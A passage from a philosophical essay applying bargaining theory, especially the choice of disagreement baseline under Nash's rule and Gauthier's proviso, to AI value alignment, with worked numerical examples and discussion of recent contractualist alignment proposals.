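Every method also requires a decision about whom to count. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, sets this question aside by assuming that we know whom the system affects and that they all have equal weight. That is reasonable in a paper about how to handle moral disagreement, but anyone who builds a system has to answer it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) calls aggregation "another value-laden process", much like choosing an ethical system.

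So a designer who does without a disagreement point still has to make value judgements. Adding and voting also lack one attraction of bargaining, the guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than without an agreement. A system that maximises the total will leave Ben with nothing if that makes the total largest.

### Stakeholders with real alternatives

Preferences alone don't determine a disagreement point, but they might when combined with facts about what each party could do without a deal. A company might be able to build its own system, for example, or a state to ban one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that building a system to serve all of humanity's preferences impartially would go against the incentives of every developer that could realistically build one. If that is right, a plan that ignores what these developers could do alone may never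 take effect.

A baseline of this kind can be a matter of fact, like Buchanan's natural distribution. But in the example of Ann's private AI system, the facts support only a minimum for her share. An arbitrator who also measures her gains from that minimum rewards her for already having computing power.

The parties' alternatives to an agreement also depend partly on rules that the agreement might change. Whether Ann can build her own system may depend on who owns the training data, whether she needs a licence, and whether she must pay for the water her data centre uses. If the agreement is meant to settle these questions, her position under the present rules is a doubtful baseline. A state can also change its own alternative by passing a law before the talks begin, much as the people in Schmidt-Trenz's model turned to attack once they expected a contract.

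People with no leverage fare worst under a factual baseline. Suppose that Ann and Ben can produce 100 units together and 30 each alone, and that a third person, Cy, can neither help nor hinder them. Nash's rule gives these results:

| Treatment of Cy | Ann | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cy is not a party | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Cy is a party, with baselines of 30, 30 and 0 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |
| Cy is a party, and all three baselines are 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

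Only the first row reflects the facts about power, because Ann and Ben lose nothing if Cy refuses. Treating Cy as a party gives him a veto he doesn't have. There may be excellent reasons to do that, but they are moral reasons, unless Ann or Ben cares about him.

Animals are in a position similar to Cy's. One can describe how they would live without an agreement, but they can't refuse one, so somebody has to decide whether to represent them and how much weight to give them. If the designers included farm animals and took present conditions as the baseline, almost any improvement would count as a gain, but the designers would be treating the animals' suffering as normal.

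A baseline is also hard to set for future people, because which people come to exist may depend on what the AI system does. Someone who would never have existed without the agreement has no position to fall back on. A designer could give such people a baseline of zero or of a decent life, but couldn't derive either one from the facts.

### Using several baselines

A designer who isn't sure which baseline is right could try several and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a system must choose between a plan that gives Ann and Ben 50 each and one that gives her 65 and him 35. As long as neither plan leaves anyone below the baseline, Nash's rule favours the equal plan when

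(50 − a)(50 − b) > (65 − a)(35 − b)

which simplifies to

a − b < 15

The designer therefore doesn't need to know the exact baseline. People who propose (30, 30), (20, 10) and (10, 20) can all accept the equal plan, because none of these baselines puts Ann 15 or more ahead, but someone who proposes (40, 10) can't accept it on these grounds.

This is a good answer to the objection when the choice stays the same across baselines, as it did for both worst-case baselines in the quarry case. When the choice changes, publishing the results for each baseline at least shows people what they disagree about. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* likewise calls transparency about aggregation essential, because different methods may lead to different versions of alignment.

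But someone has to decide which baselines to try. The six baselines for the new AI system all gave Ann at least half of the 100 units. Anyone who thinks she acquired her computing power unfairly would want to add a baseline that puts Ben ahead of her, and the range of her shares would then extend below 50. If the designer includes every baseline that anyone proposes, there may be no plan that does well from all of them, but leaving some out requires a reason, which will often be a moral one.

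The designer could also give each baseline a probability of being correct. Robinson calls a solution "epistemic" if it treats people's disagreement as evidence about what is morally true. If half the evidence favoured (30, 30) and half favoured (40, 10), the designer might average them to get (35, 20), which gives Ann 57.5 units. This treats the choice of baseline as a moral question, so it accepts the objection instead of answering it.

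### Bargaining over the baseline

It may seem better to let the stakeholders choose the baseline themselves. Suppose that Ann proposes (40, 10), Ben proposes (30, 30), and they bargain over which to use or over something in between. They are in effect choosing a final division somewhere between 65–35 and 50–50. Let x be Ann's final share. If she will raid Ben unless they settle on a baseline, Nash's rule maximises

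(x − 40)(90 − x)

and gives her 65. If they will both farm in peace until they settle on one, it maximises

(x − 30)(70 − x)

and gives her 50. The bargain over the baseline therefore confirms whichever baseline it started from. As with Lehning's separate agreement on rights, a further bargain would only move the problem back another step.

They could end the regress with a different procedure. If they tossed a coin between their two proposals, Ann would have a reason to propose (60, 0) instead of (40, 10), since winning the toss would give her 80 units instead of 65. The result of a vote would depend on who could take part. Robinson notes that people who disagree about morality need a more basic rule for making decisions, and that a deep enough disagreement may prevent them from finding one they can all accept. A group can still choose a baseline by vote, and its members may have good reasons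 to respect the result. But those reasons concern the fairness or authority of the vote, so they have to come from outside the bargain.

### What an AI designer does not have to prove

So far the parallel holds up fairly well, at least for bargains in which interests conflict directly. But the objection may not be as damaging to AI designers as it was to Gauthier, because their aims are different. He wanted to persuade people who don't yet accept any moral constraint, so his derivation fails if the proviso needs a moral premise. An AI designer usually wants rules acceptable to people who already hold conflicting moral views. The designer can say openly that nobody should profit from the power to harm others, set the baseline at (30, 30), and defend it with moral arguments, as Rawls defends equality.

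*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, summarizes Gauthier's theory as having people bargain from positions "they attained without disadvantaging others". Gauthier had to argue for that condition, but the test can stipulate it because its aim is to check whether a model can reason within his theory.

Even if the designer may assume a fair baseline, a bargaining rule can still be useful because it takes into account what each party cares about. In the case of water and personal records, the designer needs that information, as well as a standard of fairness, to find that Ann and Ben can both get 80. In a plain division of 100 units, bargaining may add little, since the designer could choose the fair division directly.

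The objection does undermine a claim to neutrality. A company can't truthfully say that its system is neutral and merely carries out what stakeholders would agree to if the result depends on a baseline the company chose. Robinson quotes the researcher Seth Baum, who makes a similar point about social choice: "There is no single aggregate ethical view of society." There are many, depending on how one combines people's views.

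The objection also makes it harder to claim legitimacy among people who dispute the baseline. If Ben thinks the bargain should start from (30, 30), the company can't justify giving him 35 units by telling him he would have agreed to this from (40, 10). Robinson observes that people can dispute both what they would agree to under idealised conditions and how much such an agreement matters morally. Appealing to a hypothetical agreement may then mean relying on another contested moral theory.

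This is a particular problem for anyone who favours compromise on the principle that a system shouldn't presuppose contested moral claims. Robinson sets out an argument of this kind, based on some people's doubt that there are moral facts. If the principle rules out building a disputed moral theory into the system, it also seems to rule out a disputed baseline. A defender could relax the principle to allow a baseline that a legitimate public body chose. That may be the best reply, but the legitimacy would then come from the public body and not from the bargain.

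Even if the objection succeeds, Nash's rule still works without a common scale of utility and still finds agreements that leave nobody below the chosen baseline. People who accept the same baseline can use the rule without trouble. The objection also gives them no reason to switch to voting or adding up utilities, since those methods involve contestable judgements too.

A designer is back in Gauthier's position when someone doesn't care about fairness and can do better alone. For example, if Ann can get 60 units from her own system, a fair baseline that gives her 50 won't persuade her to join. The designer must offer her more, find someone who can compel her, or go ahead without her. Rival companies and states may be in Ann's position. Stating a moral premise openly protects the designer from a charge of circularity but doesn't give powerful parties a reason to cooperate.

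### Agreed norms instead of aggregated preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its role, rather than with aggregate preferences. The system's stakeholders would negotiate these norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming other people. On this view, preferences are evidence about people's values and reasons, and a system that satisfied people's preferences perfectly might still do the wrong thing.

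People who would never agree on how to rank every possible outcome may still agree on a norm, such as that a car should stop at a red light. They can also accept the same norm for different reasons, which makes it less important to settle on one baseline. And because different systems can follow different norms, people don't need a single agreement that covers everything.

A baseline is still needed, however. If a norm is fair because everyone gains from it, those gains must be measured against something. The paper refers to an "originally fair bargaining position", which puts fairness into the baseline. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding view, taken from Scanlon, that norms must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This view doesn't require anyone to calculate gains from a disagreement point, but whether Ben can reasonably reject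 a norm still depends partly on what he is entitled to without it.

Their copyright example shows how a baseline can reappear. Most users might enjoy a language model that writes stories copied from copyrighted books. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, perhaps because respecting people requires taking their ownership claims seriously. Suppose an AI company gains 60 from copying and an author loses 20. If the author has a veto, the company gets nothing without her consent, and an equal split of the net gain leaves each of them 20 better off. If the company may copy freely unless they agree otherwise, it keeps 60 and the author loses 20. Granting the veto amounts to choosing a baseline, because the veto determines what happens without an agreement.

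Zhi-Xuan and colleagues openly acknowledge this kind of judgement. They say that comparing how well off different people are needs a moral justification that utility theory can't supply, and that fair agreement needs political institutions as well as better algorithms. The objection to Gauthier therefore does their proposal little harm. But part of the problem remains after moving from preferences to norms, because people still have to decide what starting position is fair for negotiating the norms.

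### Resource-rational contractualism

Real negotiation among everyone an AI system affects would be slow and expensive. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that a system should approximate the agreement people would reach, and spend more effort on this when the stakes are high or the case is unusual. It might follow a rule in a routine case and simulate a negotiation, which they call virtual bargaining, in a harder one. Sometimes it should ask the people themselves.

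They tested the idea on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, half of them easy and half hard. In the hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. For instance, an agent might need to open a protected file belonging to a colleague whom nobody can reach. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both, but produced the most text. Models told to first choose a method were usually accurate and produced an amount of text between the other two.

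The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, assuming that a property owner would waive her rights if she stood to gain. The cases thus take existing property rights as given, and the models have to judge whether the owner would agree to an exception. The experiment shows that models can find a mutually beneficial departure from a given baseline. It wasn't designed to test whether they can choose the baseline, which would require cases in which people disagree about who owns the file.

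The instructions in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), the version of the paper with the experiment's prompts, give the model a good deal of discretion. The model must list everyone involved and the possible actions, work out what each person would consent to, treat the result as the moral answer, and ignore any other ideas about morality it has learned. To simulate Ben's consent, it must also assume something about what would happen to him if he refused.

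The formal version of the theory does include a baseline. It measures mutual benefit by Nash's product, with each person's gain counted from a "non-cooperative baseline", and the system should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the method's costs. The baseline can therefore affect how much reasoning the system does as well as what it recommends. Suppose a simple rule would give Ann and Ben 50 each, and a simulated negotiation would give them 52 each at an extra cost of 100, measured on the same scale as the product. If the baseline is (30, 30), negotiation raises the product from 400 to 484, which is less than the extra cost, so the system should use the simple rule. If the baseline is (40, 10), negotiation raises the product from 400 to 504, so the system should simulate the negotiation.

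Levine and colleagues also say that a contract should leave each person better off than their "best outside option", provided the agreement involves no deception, manipulation or coercion. Ann's best outside option is the raid. If the ban on coercion excludes only threats made during the negotiation, she still starts from 40. If it also excludes what she could take by force if the talks failed, she starts from 30, and the ban has the same effect as Gauthier's proviso. Levine and colleagues present contractualism as a normative ideal, so they can adopt the stronger ban without deriving it from self-interest. They would still have to say which ban they mean, because the choice makes a difference of 15 units to Ben.
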